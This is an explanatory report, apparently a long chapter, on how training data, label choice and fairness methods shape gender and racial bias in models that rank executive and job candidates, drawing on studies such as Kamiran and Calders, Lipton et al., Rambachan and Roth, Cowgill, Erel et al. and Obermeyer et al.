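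A gap remains because the weights correct each sex's overall rate, not the rate at each level of ability. They undercorrect for strong women and slightly overcorrect for weak women, who end up at 9.4% compared with 8.9% for weak men. Calculating the weights separately for strong and weak executives would give strong executives of both sexes a rate of exactly 27% and weak ones exactly 9%. To do this, a real company would need a trustworthy measure of ability.

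Without such a measure, reweighing also removes differences that have a good explanation. It would equalise the two appointment rates even if the men in an archive really were better qualified on average. Reweighing also counts the 20 appointed women as 36, so anything peculiar to their careers has more influence on the model.

Kamiran and Calders also propose changing the labels, which they call massaging. In the archive, a developer would change the labels of 16 women from "passed over" to "appointed" and of 16 men from "appointed" to "passed over", which again brings both rates to 18%. The developer uses a ranking model to help choose whose labels to change. In their experiments, massaging reduced discrimination effectively with minimal loss of accuracy, as did a method that duplicates or drops borderline cases.

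They describe a trade-off in which a model that is allowed to discriminate more can generally be more accurate. But accuracy here is measured against the recorded decisions, so if those decisions were biased, some of the accuracy lost by reducing discrimination is agreement with the bias.

### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer can instead leave the records unchanged and add a fairness constraint to training. Training then minimizes the loss only among models that meet some requirement, such as equal average scores for men and women. A softer version adds to the loss a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups, and the developer decides how much weight to give it.

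Suppose a model of the archive adds a fixed number of points for strength and a fixed number for an unbroken career. Men and women are equally strong, so points for strength raise both averages equally. Unbroken careers are twice as common among men, so points for them would raise the men's average more. To meet the constraint, the model must give no points for an unbroken career. All twenty strong candidates in the slate then score 0.27.

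The constraint works this well because the men and women in the archive are equally able. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows what can happen when one group has more of a relevant qualification. The paper examines methods that use gender to train a model but not to make decisions with it. These methods aim to apply the same rule to everyone and still select men and women at similar rates.

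In their hiring example, the researchers generated 2,000 artificial records, each equally likely to be for a man or a woman. In this simulated data, employers hired solely on work experience, and men averaged 11 years while women averaged 5. The records also included hair length, which did not affect hiring, although women had longer hair on average.

Constrained training nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring candidates with long hair. The model could not favour women directly, so it used a trait that was more common among women in the data. It rejected several women with at least 12 years of experience because they had short hair, although employers would have hired them under the old practice. It also selected several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

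Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The actual admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model admitted. Five of them were women, and all five had characteristics more typical of the male applicants.

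*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. In admissions, such a method favours applicants from fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants from male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This could discourage women from entering fields where they are scarce. An executive search could similarly favour careers in human resources over careers in operations.

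Constrained training also changes what the scores mean. An ordinary model estimates the chance that a board would appoint someone, even if boards are biased. Lipton and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a constrained model's scores estimate.

They argue instead for using gender openly when choosing candidates. The company keeps the ordinary scores but applies a separate cut-off to each sex. They prove that, if the estimates are accurate, no other method that selects the same share of men and the same share of women agrees better with the recorded outcomes. Separate cut-offs also preserve the order of candidates within each sex, and a company can set them so that no woman loses a place.

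In the admissions data, the ordinary model had an impact ratio of 0.714. The constrained method raised it to at most 0.776. Separate cut-offs raised it to 0.783 at the same accuracy, and close to 1 with a further loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

For the slate of twenty, separate cut-offs for men and women could select five of each, even though the model scores the men 0.30 and the women 0.15. The scores would still contain the boards' bias, so someone must decide how far to correct for it. Equal selection rates suit this slate because everyone on it is equally able, but the records of a real search would not show whether that was true of its candidates. The company would also be rejecting some men explicitly because of their sex, despite their scoring higher than the women it selected, and employment law may forbid this.

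## How does the choice of training examples change the result?

Reweighing, fairness constraints and separate cut-offs all start from records that have already been collected. The choice of whose records to collect can itself create or enlarge a model's preference for men, even if every record is accurate.

### The comparison group

A model that predicts appointments learns what distinguishes CEOs from everyone else in the training data. The example archive includes the 820 executives whom boards passed over. A real company may have good records only of the people it appointed, and would then have to find a comparison group elsewhere.

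The odds for each sex are the number of CEOs divided by the number of people in the comparison group. Boards passed over 640 men and 180 women, so the odds are 160/640 = 0.25 for men and 20/180 = 0.11 for women, which favours men 2.25 to 1. Suppose the company instead compares the CEOs with a random sample of 820 working adults, half of them men. The odds become 160/410 = 0.39 for men and 20/410 = 0.049 for women, which favours men 8 to 1, even though the CEOs are the same people and every record is correct.

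The passed-over executives include 3.56 men for every woman, and 2.25 × 3.56 = 8. The second model has therefore learned from the shortage of women among executives as well as from the boards' choices. It gives women lower scores partly because fewer women than men become executives, even though the women a company is considering for CEO are already executives.

The larger gap also changes the order of the candidates. Suppose half the working adults of each sex are strong, as in the archive.

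| Group | CEOs | Passed-over executives | Score | Working adults | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 120 | 280 | 0.30 | 205 | 0.37 |
| Strong women | 15 | 85 | 0.15 | 205 | 0.07 |
| Weak men | 40 | 360 | 0.10 | 205 | 0.16 |
| Weak women | 5 | 95 | 0.05 | 205 | 0.02 |

When the comparison group is passed-over executives, strong women rank above weak men. When it is working adults, every man ranks above every woman.

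This can happen even if boards are fair. If boards had appointed women at the same rate as equally able men, the archive would contain 40 female CEOs, but a comparison with working adults would still favour men 4 to 1. A strong woman would score 0.13 and a weak man 0.16, so the model would rank her below him even though the boards had not favoured men.

A feature that records executive experience could help in principle, because the model could then compare CEOs with other executives. But a random sample of 820 working adults contains hardly any executives. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't change the ratio between the sexes. With 1,640 working adults, the odds for both sexes would halve, so they would still favour men 8 to 1.

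Some vendors do use outside comparison groups. The assessment company pymetrics trains each client's model by comparing at least 50 of the client's current employees with random profiles from pymetrics's own database, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

The remedy is a comparison group that matches the decision. A company choosing among executives should compare past CEOs with executives whom boards could have appointed instead. The pools of executives and directors in He and Whited are such groups. A model trained this way doesn't learn the make-up of the pipeline, but it still learns the boards' own preference of 2.25 to 1.

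A narrower group can also hide that preference. Suppose boards shortlisted 320 men and 40 women, then appointed half of each. If the model compares appointees only with runners-up, the odds of appointment are 160/160 for men and 20/20 for women, so it learns no preference between them. The boards discriminated earlier, when they drew up the shortlists. The training examples also leave out the 640 executives who never reached a shortlist, so the model may rank people like them inaccurately.

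### Learning from twenty women

The model learns about successful women from only 20 people, compared with 160 for men. If a woman's true chance of appointment is 10%, the number of female CEOs would vary by luck between about 12 and 28 (6% to 14% of the women) in 95% of archives this size. For men, whose true chance is 20%, the range is only 17% to 23%.

The problem gets worse when a model learns separate weights for women, based on what successful women have in common. Suppose a quarter of all executives have worked abroad, and boards don't care about it. There is about a one in five chance that at least 40% or at most 10% of the 20 female CEOs will have worked abroad. Among the 160 male CEOs, a deviation that large would almost never occur. With 100 irrelevant features like this one, about 19 would seem to matter a great deal for women, and the model would reward or penalise female candidates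 for them.

Developers usually penalise large weights so that a model keeps only the patterns with enough evidence. This removes many false patterns, but it may also remove real patterns in women's careers, which have less evidence.

Collecting more cases reduces random error slowly. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it would take 80 female CEOs instead of 20. No single company has appointed that many. Even Bilokha and colleagues had only 342 women's first appointments. Going further back in time adds mostly men, and combining companies mixes the choices of boards that may have wanted different things.

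A developer can instead resample the existing records by deleting some or copying others. Developers usually do this to balance men and women, but the result depends on which records they balance.

| What the developer balances | Male CEOs and men passed over | Female CEOs and women passed over | Odds in favour of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 and 640 | 20 and 180 | 2.25 to 1 |
| The whole archive | 40 and 160 | 20 and 180 | 2.25 to 1 |
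| Only the executives passed over | 160 and 180 | 20 and 180 | 8 to 1 |
| CEOs and passed-over executives separately | 20 and 180 | 20 and 180 | 1 to 1 |

Deleting men at random from the whole archive doesn't change their appointment rate, so the preference stays the same. Balancing only the comparison group deletes most of the evidence that boards also turned down many men, even though it may look fair. The result is as bad for women as the comparison with working adults.

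Balancing both groups separately equalises the overall rates, as reweighing does, but it discards 600 of the 800 men. The developer could instead keep all the men and copy women's records, but this would add no information, because 160 records of female CEOs would still describe only 20 careers.

### Gender Shades and unequal error rates

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed how much a system's error rate can differ between groups. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. The right answers in this task don't depend on a biased board's judgment.

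Buolamwini and Gebru examined two public collections of photographs used to test facial analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other, while women with darker skin made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. The researchers therefore assembled a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

On this collection, the products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. This difference was not visible in their overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%. Photo quality does not fully explain the difference, because the South African photographs were consistent in pose and lighting, and all of Microsoft's errors on them were on darker-skinned women.

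The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the claim that unbalanced data caused the unequal errors is an inference, though people often cite the study as proof of it. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. The improvements at the three audited companies show that the gap was not an unavoidable feature of the task.

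Error rates differ between demographic groups in face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Under-representing a group in the training images can raise its rate of false matches, according to *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of tests by the US standards agency NIST. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained in the agency's September results.

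The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that more balanced data can reduce these gaps but probably won't eliminate them in the near term. Training sets are so large that developers struggle even to find out who is in them, and other causes of the gaps are harder to control.

In a test at a lower accuracy setting, the facial recognition system that British police use to search their national database had a false positive rate of 0.04% for white people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

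Adding more training examples reduces bias more effectively in facial analysis than in executive search. A developer can usually label a new photograph correctly, but the label on another female executive's record comes from a board's decision about her, which may itself be biased.

### Outcomes exist only for the people boards chose

Suppose the company predicts who will succeed as CEO instead of who will be appointed, and that strong executives succeed while weak ones fail. The archive can show how the 180 appointees performed, but nobody knows how the other 820 executives would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes the data contain.

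One way to fill the gap is to count every candidate the boards passed over as a failure. In the archive, 120 of the 400 strong men and 15 of the 100 strong women would then count as successes. The model would score strong men 0.30 and strong women 0.15, the same scores it would give if it were predicting appointments. The label is supposed to measure success, but it still contains the boards' preference, since 85 strong women count as failures only because no board appointed them.

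In hiring, Li and colleagues describe this approach as common but reject it because it confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. They cite Rambachan and Roth, who found that such methods tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

The developer could instead train the model only on candidates who were appointed CEO. In the archive, 120 of the 160 men appointed and 15 of the 20 women appointed succeeded. That is 75% of each group, so the training data would give the model no basis for ranking men higher.

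This approach works only if the people boards chose resemble the people with similar records whom they passed over. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 theatre majors apply for jobs and recruiters interview five. If the recruiters saw something promising in those five that the data do not record, a model trained on them will overrate the other 45. When nobody has chosen a certain kind of candidate, the data contain no evidence about how such people would do. If the model never selects them either, no results will show whether it was wrong, and its choices can leave the same gap in the next set of training data.

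### Choosing candidates in order to learn about them

A company can fill such gaps by deliberately selecting some candidates the model is uncertain about, a strategy called exploration. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues tested this strategy for choosing whom to interview, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm from January 2016 to April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

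The researchers compared the recruiters with two models. Both models started with the same data on applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 and estimated the chance that the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. The conventional model selected the applicants with the highest estimates. Its AUC was 0.64, so its predictions were only moderately better than guessing.

The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants whose features were unusual in the training data. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance for each of two applicants, then adds 0.04 for the one with a familiar profile and 0.12 for the one with an unusual profile. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.22, so the applicant with the unusual profile gets the interview. The outcome is then added to the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

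From January 2018, each model selected as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers updated both models after every 100 applications.

| Who selected the applicants | Share the firm would hire | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Conventional model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The exploring model selected more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters, and its selections were also much more likely to be people the firm would hire. Nobody had instructed it to increase diversity. However, it helped women less than the conventional model did. Exploration favours unusual profiles, and women already made up a third of the applicants.

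The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred how those applicants would have done from the results of similar people whom the firm did interview. This assumes that recruiters had no useful information that was missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw only the submitted applications.

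Two other comparisons support the estimates. In the first, the researchers took only applicants whom the firm had interviewed and ranked them by the conventional model's scores and by the recruiters' estimated preferences. The firm hired 17% of those who were in the top half of only the model's ranking, compared with 7% of those who were in the top half of only the recruiters' ranking.

The second used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the data missed, the strict ones should have chosen better people, but the applicants they selected were no more likely to get the job than those selected by more lenient recruiters.

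Li and colleagues also tested the exploring model without access to race, ethnicity or gender. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among its selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share. They then gave the conventional model a quota that required its selections to match the racial make-up of the applicants. The firm would have hired only about 10% of these selections. The researchers attribute this to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applications, which forced the model to take a set number from each group even when a batch contained few strong candidates.

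One simulation steadily raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the conventional model, which rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data on them. When another simulation lowered the quality of applicants from a minority group, the exploring model selected far fewer of them. Exploration therefore does not guarantee any group a share of the places.

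The study was a reconstruction from old records, so the models could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had interviewed. Neither model showed clear signs of learning during the 16 months of real data, and the evidence that exploration speeds up learning comes from the simulations. The study also measured quality by the firm's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. Performance ratings, which existed for only a few hundred employees, gave no sign that the recruiters had accepted lower hiring rates to find people who would do better in the job.

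Exploration corrects for a lack of evidence, not for biased labels. In the example archive, a typical bonus would be 1.96 standard errors, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. Adding it raises the score of strong women from 0.15 to 0.22 and that of strong men from 0.30 to about 0.34. The women gain more because the archive contains fewer of them, but the men still rank first. The archive already holds ample evidence that boards appointed women less often, and exploring will not change the ranking while boards continue to do so.

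A company also appoints a CEO only once every few years, too rarely to learn by experiment, and a poor choice is very expensive. Exploration is more practical for interviews and promotions to junior management, where a company makes many decisions and each mistake costs less. Those decisions also shape the pool from which boards later choose a CEO.

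## Does biased history always produce a biased model?

If the bias comes from boards' decisions, a company can train its model to predict a different label instead. The effect of biased history on a model depends on this choice, which the common phrase "bias in, bias out" leaves out. Two models trained on the records of the same biased boards can learn opposite preferences, one for men and the other for women, if they predict different labels.

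The example archive contains two labels: whom boards appointed, and how the 180 appointees performed as CEO. The company wants a third, how each of the 1,000 executives would have performed if appointed, but no archive can record that.

Training a model on the appointees' performance in the original archive gave men no advantage, but this result depended on how the boards discriminated. They halved the appointment rate for strong and weak women alike, so the women they chose were no better than the men they chose.

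### How a higher bar can raise women's scores

Suppose boards still appointed 160 men and 20 women, but held women to a much higher standard, appointing 19% of the strong women and 1% of the weak ones. Then 19 of the 20 female CEOs are strong (95%), compared with 120 of the 160 male CEOs (75%). Suppose also that directors judged strength in interviews and did not record it in the archive. With gender as the only feature, each label gives a different result.

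| Label | Training data | Men's score | Women's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed | All 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Men |
| Appointed and successful, with everyone else counted as a failure | All 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.095 | Men |
| Successful as CEO | The 180 appointees | 0.75 | 0.95 | Women |
| Would succeed if appointed | Nobody can observe this | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

On the slate of ten strong men and ten strong women, a model trained on the CEOs' performance would rank all ten women above all ten men. This ranking is also wrong, since men and women in the archive are equally able. The model overestimates everyone because boards picked better-than-average candidates, but it overestimates women by 45 percentage points and men by only 25.

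Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this effect bias reversal. They prove that it follows from three premises:

- The labels are selective, so outcomes exist only for the people whom a decision-maker chose.
- The decision-maker demands more of one group, as if choosing its members carried an extra cost. The reason may be dislike, a real cost or a mistaken belief.
- The decision-maker also knows something that helps to predict the outcome and is missing from the training data, such as an impression from an interview.

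In the hiring version, a manager hires a man if his expected productivity is at least *c*, and a woman only if hers is at least *c* + *t*, where *t* measures the bias. A model trained on the people hired predicts a woman's productivity as the true average for all women with her recorded features, plus the average amount by which those who were hired exceeded it. They exceeded it because the manager saw qualities that aren't in the data. Raising *t* excludes the weakest of the women who would otherwise have been hired, so this amount grows and the model's predictions for women rise. Its predictions for men stay the same.

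The theorem compares more biased managers with less biased ones. It guarantees that women's scores will not fall as the bar for them rises, and they will usually increase, but it doesn't guarantee that women will rank above men. By the same logic, if boards lowered the bar for a group, its appointees would perform worse on average and the model would rank the group lower.

Rambachan and Roth developed the argument using police searches, where bias adds cases to the data instead of removing them. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. A model trained on the results therefore gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores than it would if the officers had been unbiased.

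The researchers tested this in a simulation with records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They selectively deleted searches to create datasets with different amounts of bias, and hid the officer's stated reason for the stop from the model. As the bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer of them in the riskier half. Models trained to predict whether officers had searched a person, or whether they had searched the person and found something, placed more Black pedestrians in that half as the bias grew. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the simulation shows that the mechanism works in realistic data, but not that real police records have this effect.

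Deleting gender from the data may not remove the reversal. Suppose the archive again records career breaks, with unbroken careers for 80% of the men and 40% of the women. Among the CEOs, about 136 had an unbroken career, nearly all of whom were men. About 44 had taken a break, including 12 women. A model without gender would score candidates with an unbroken career 0.76 and those with a break 0.80. Career history would therefore act as a proxy that favours women, although it counted against them when the label was appointment.

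VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading language models have also favoured female candidates over equally qualified men. Selective labels probably do not explain this preference.

### When the reversal fails

Boards would have to be remarkably good at telling strong candidates from weak ones to choose 19 strong women and only 1 weak one. Suppose instead that boards grade every candidate, and that the grades of strong and weak candidates follow bell curves of the same width. The pass mark for men admits 30% of the strong and 10% of the weak, as in the archive. A higher pass mark that admitted 20 women would let through about 16 strong ones and 4 weak ones. Women would then score 0.80 and men 0.75, which would still rank every woman above every man. But the scores would tie if 15 of the women were strong instead of 16, and no company should trust a ranking that depends on so little evidence.

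If boards judge women less accurately than men, the result can be reversed. Directors who have worked with few women might appoint 12% of the strong women and 8% of the weak ones. Only 60% of the female CEOs would then succeed, and the model would rank women below men. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their result may not hold when discrimination comes from stereotypes or from less accurate judgements about one group.

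The reversal also does not occur if the archive records everything the directors knew. If strength is a feature, the model learns that stronger CEOs are more likely to succeed, and it gives equally strong men and women the same score. A more complete record therefore protects against this kind of bias in either direction.

The proof also assumes that the outcome is measured without bias. Suppose directors rate CEOs and mark some successful women as failures. If they misjudge 4 of the 19 strong women, the female success rate falls from 95% to 75% and the two sexes tie. If they misjudge 5, men rank first. In the milder case with 16 strong women, misjudging 2 is enough to put men first.

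Harder assignments have the same effect even if every rating is accurate. Boards may be more willing to try a woman when a company is already in trouble, a pattern researchers call the glass cliff. If 5 of the 19 strong women took over companies that nobody could have saved, their records would show 5 failures. The model would learn that women are riskier appointments, although the risk came from the companies. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing each CEO with others who took over similar companies in similar condition, but only if the archive records each company's condition at the time.

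Several of these conditions can operate at once, so theory alone cannot predict the direction of the bias.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

A model can also improve on biased people when its label comes partly from their decisions, provided that they are inconsistent enough. Cowgill (2020) sets out the argument in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* with a recruiter who must choose one of two candidates to interview. One candidate is more likely to pass, but the recruiter is biased towards the other. The recruiter's choices also contain noise, which is random variation unrelated to the candidates. It may come from the recruiter's mood, the weather, or which recruiter happens to get the application.

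Suppose recruiters interview one candidate from each pair, where the woman has a 60% chance of passing the interview and the man has a 30% chance. The data record only who received a job offer, so a candidate without an interview counts as a failure. If recruiters choose the woman in 40% of pairs and the man in 60%, women receive offers in 24% of pairs (0.4 × 0.6) and men in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). A model trained on these data always picks the woman because women received more offers, even though recruiters favored men.

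If recruiters choose the woman in only 20% of the pairs, the figures are 12% for women and 24% for men. The model then always picks the man. This is worse than leaving the decision to the recruiters, who sometimes choose the woman.

The model picks the better candidate only if recruiters chose her often enough. If *p* is her chance of passing and *r* is the man's, recruiters must have chosen her in more than *r* / (*p* + *r*) of the pairs, which here is one third. This threshold falls as her chance rises relative to his. With chances of 90% and 10%, recruiters would need to choose her in just over 10% of the pairs.

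This also means that noise cannot ensure equal treatment for a woman in the example archive who is just as able as the man, though it can help the model identify a woman who is better than the man recruiters prefer. When the two are equally able, the threshold is one half. Recruiters who favour men even slightly fall below it, so the model always picks the man.

Even above the threshold, the model underestimates the disfavoured group. In the first example, the woman is twice as likely as the man to pass, but her score is only a third higher than his. Cowgill shows that the model would get the ratio right only if recruiters had chosen at random.

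Biased assessment after selection makes the problem worse. If interviewers failed half of the women who deserved to pass, the woman's recorded chance of passing would fall from 60% to 30%, the same as the man's, and the recruiters' noise would no longer help.

Rambachan and Roth reach a less hopeful conclusion about this kind of label, proving that a group's scores fall as the bias against it grows. Their result is compatible with Cowgill's because they compare models trained on more and less biased decisions, while Cowgill compares a model with the people whose decisions it learned from. A model can inherit some of those people's bias and still be less biased than they are.

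Cowgill's argument also suggests caution about the common practice of treating close agreement with past decisions as a sign of a good model. A model agrees closely with past decisions when they were consistent, but it cannot correct consistent bias. Weaker agreement may mean that the decisions were noisy enough for the model to improve on them.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested a model of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. The features came from the résumés and included schools, employers, skills and wording, but generally not names or demographic data. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer. Human screeners had decided who got an interview, and the developers did not correct for this.

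Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these to receive an interview automatically and left the other half to its usual screeners. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't treat the model's choices differently.

The screeners interviewed about 50% of the candidates left to them. About 80% of the automatic group were interviewed, and the other 20% withdrew. The difference of 30 percentage points is the share of candidates whom the model approved but the screeners would have rejected. Because the groups were split at random, dividing the extra job offers by the extra interviews gives the share of these candidates who received offers.

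They passed their interviews 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners approved. About 87% of those offered a job accepted. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. This measure is crude, since a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer lines, but the company did not reward employees for writing more.

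The model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less elite colleges, and people without referrals or previous experience. Cowgill attributes the gains to candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because the 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

The experiment also shows why a model's weights are a poor guide to its effects. A model that gives applicants lower scores for inexperience can still help them if the screeners penalized them more. Cowgill found that the model's weight on a characteristic was often opposite in sign to the model's effect on applicants with that characteristic.

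This method suits software hiring better than choosing a CEO. The company had thousands of past decisions by many screeners, and it made an offer to everyone who met its standard. A board fills one post at a time, and if many boards consistently preferred men, a model would have little noise to learn from.

### Predicting how directors will perform

In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) studied a decision closer to choosing a CEO. They trained models to predict how well new board members would do, rather than whom a company would appoint. Their data cover independent directors who joined the boards of listed US companies between 2000 and 2014.

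The researchers used shareholder support as the label. They took each new director's share of the vote in re-elections, subtracted the average for all directors up for election at the same company that year, and averaged the result over the first three years. Nearly all directors win easily, with about 95% of the vote on average, so the label depends on small differences. Earlier research had linked those differences to directors' later departures and to the stock market's reaction when directors leave.

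The researchers trained the models on 18,476 appointments from 2000 to 2011 and tested them on 5,578 appointments from 2012 to 2014. One of the best models was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Directors in its lowest percentile later received 3.1 percentage points less support than their colleagues, while those in its highest percentile received 1.2 points more. The predictions of an ordinary linear regression had no relation to the results.

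Good predictions about appointed directors do not show that a company could have found anyone better, so the researchers assembled a pool of alternative candidates for each appointment. Each pool consisted of people who had joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles, within a year of the appointment, and were therefore evidently willing to serve on a board in that area. The pools averaged 147 candidates. The researchers used the votes each candidate received at the smaller company as a proxy for the votes they would have received at the larger one.

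Directors in the lowest tenth of the model's predictions ranked on average at the 23rd percentile of these alternatives, and those in the highest tenth ranked at the 80th. Companies had therefore appointed people whose poor results were predictable, even though better candidates were probably available.

These predictably unpopular directors were more likely to be male than the candidates the model preferred, and they had larger professional networks and more current and past directorships. Erel and colleagues conclude that companies overvalue these traits. Companies with weaker corporate governance were more likely to appoint such directors.

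The choice of label matters because a trait that helps someone get a job, such as being well connected, may not help her do it well. A model trained to predict which women become CEO would rank candidates higher for a central position in a professional network, which was one of the best predictors in Bilokha and colleagues' data. But a model of shareholder support showed that companies gave too much weight to large networks, though the two studies concern different jobs and measure networks differently.

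Shareholder support is also a flawed label. Many large investors consult proxy advisers, which recommend how to vote. In 2010 ISS, one of the main advisers, introduced guidelines that favoured proposals to put more women on boards, so some of the support for female directors may reflect voting policy rather than performance. However, Erel and colleagues found similar results at companies whose largest institutional investors held big stakes, and such investors tend to vote more independently. Also, fewer than 20% of the appointments in the training data came after the guidelines.

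The researchers also checked the predictions against share prices. Relative to expectations, a company's shares fell 1.94% over the three days around the announcement of a new director if that director was in the lowest tenth of predictions, and rose 0.75% if the director was in the highest tenth. This suggests that the model had learned something investors cared about beyond how they would vote.

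Bias reversal could explain part of the women's advantage. If companies held women to a higher standard, the women they appointed would be better on average than the men, and a model would learn to favour women in general. The comparison pools don't rule this out, because everyone in them had also been chosen by some board. The study cannot show how well the model would judge people no board has ever appointed.

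Researchers can learn more about rejected candidates by following them into other jobs. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on AI-assessed interviews, tracked applicants' later careers and found that the AI's assessments predicted their success in finding employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But later employment depends on other employers' decisions, so this label can also contain bias.

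### When the label itself disadvantages a group

Predicting an outcome instead of a human decision does not always prevent bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

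Sick people generally need more treatment, so cost seems a reasonable substitute. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model did not use race as a feature, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Giving equally sick patients the same priority would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

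The data contained costs for every patient, so selective labels did not cause the problem. Data on more patients or more accurate predictions would not have solved it, since even a perfect forecast of costs would have underestimated the needs of Black patients.

Changing the label helped. The researchers trained new models on the same data, using different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients rated as highest risk when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the company that made the original model and found that a label combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

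A company ranking CEO candidates faces a similar choice. Suppose a man adds $500 million to the annual profit of a company that was earning $10 billion, and a woman adds $160 million at a company that was earning $2 billion. He did better if the label is added profit in dollars, but she did better if it is percentage growth, with 8% against his 5%. American women often lead smaller companies than men do, so a label in dollars would put many of them at a disadvantage. But percentage growth overstates the performance of anyone who takes over when profits are unusually low.

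The right label depends on what the company wants from its chief executive, which can't be determined from the data. Someone has to choose a label, and that choice can introduce or remove bias. Before the choice is made, a developer can train one model for each plausible label and show the directors which candidates move up or down. If women rank much lower under one label, the directors can ask whether that label measures how well a person leads or how large a company she was given to run.

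## Do language models rank men above women?

Instead of using an archive, a company can paste candidates' profiles into a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask who would make the best chief executive. These models learned from a vast amount of text about men, women and jobs, rather than from the boards' decisions. In most of the recent tests, they slightly favoured women over men with identical qualifications. However, some models favoured men, and one popular model gave its highest scores to older men, who are common among candidates for CEO.

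### How text links gender to jobs

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text. Suppose "he" follows "the chief executive said that" nine times as often as "she". Training then pushes the model towards giving "he" nine times the probability of "she", just as it pushed the score of strong women in the example archive towards 0.15. The model can learn that chief executives are usually men without seeing a hiring record.

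Researchers first measured such associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. Two early studies, Bolukbasi et al. (2016) and Caliskan et al. (2017), compared the distances between job titles and words for men and women. *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025) reports that these studies found systematic stereotypes about occupations. Later work showed that methods for removing these associations did not fully succeed.

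A researcher can place a job on a scale from female to male by taking its average distance from words such as "woman", "she" and "girl" and subtracting its average distance from "man", "he" and "boy". If "director" were 0.45 from the female words and 0.30 from the male ones, it would score 0.15, on the male side of zero.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) applied a version of this method to 3,495 occupations and social roles, and added a second scale from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, so roles with more male associations also tended to have older ones. "Intern" and "secretary" were among the young, female roles, and "director of research" and "chief of staff" were among the old, male ones. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

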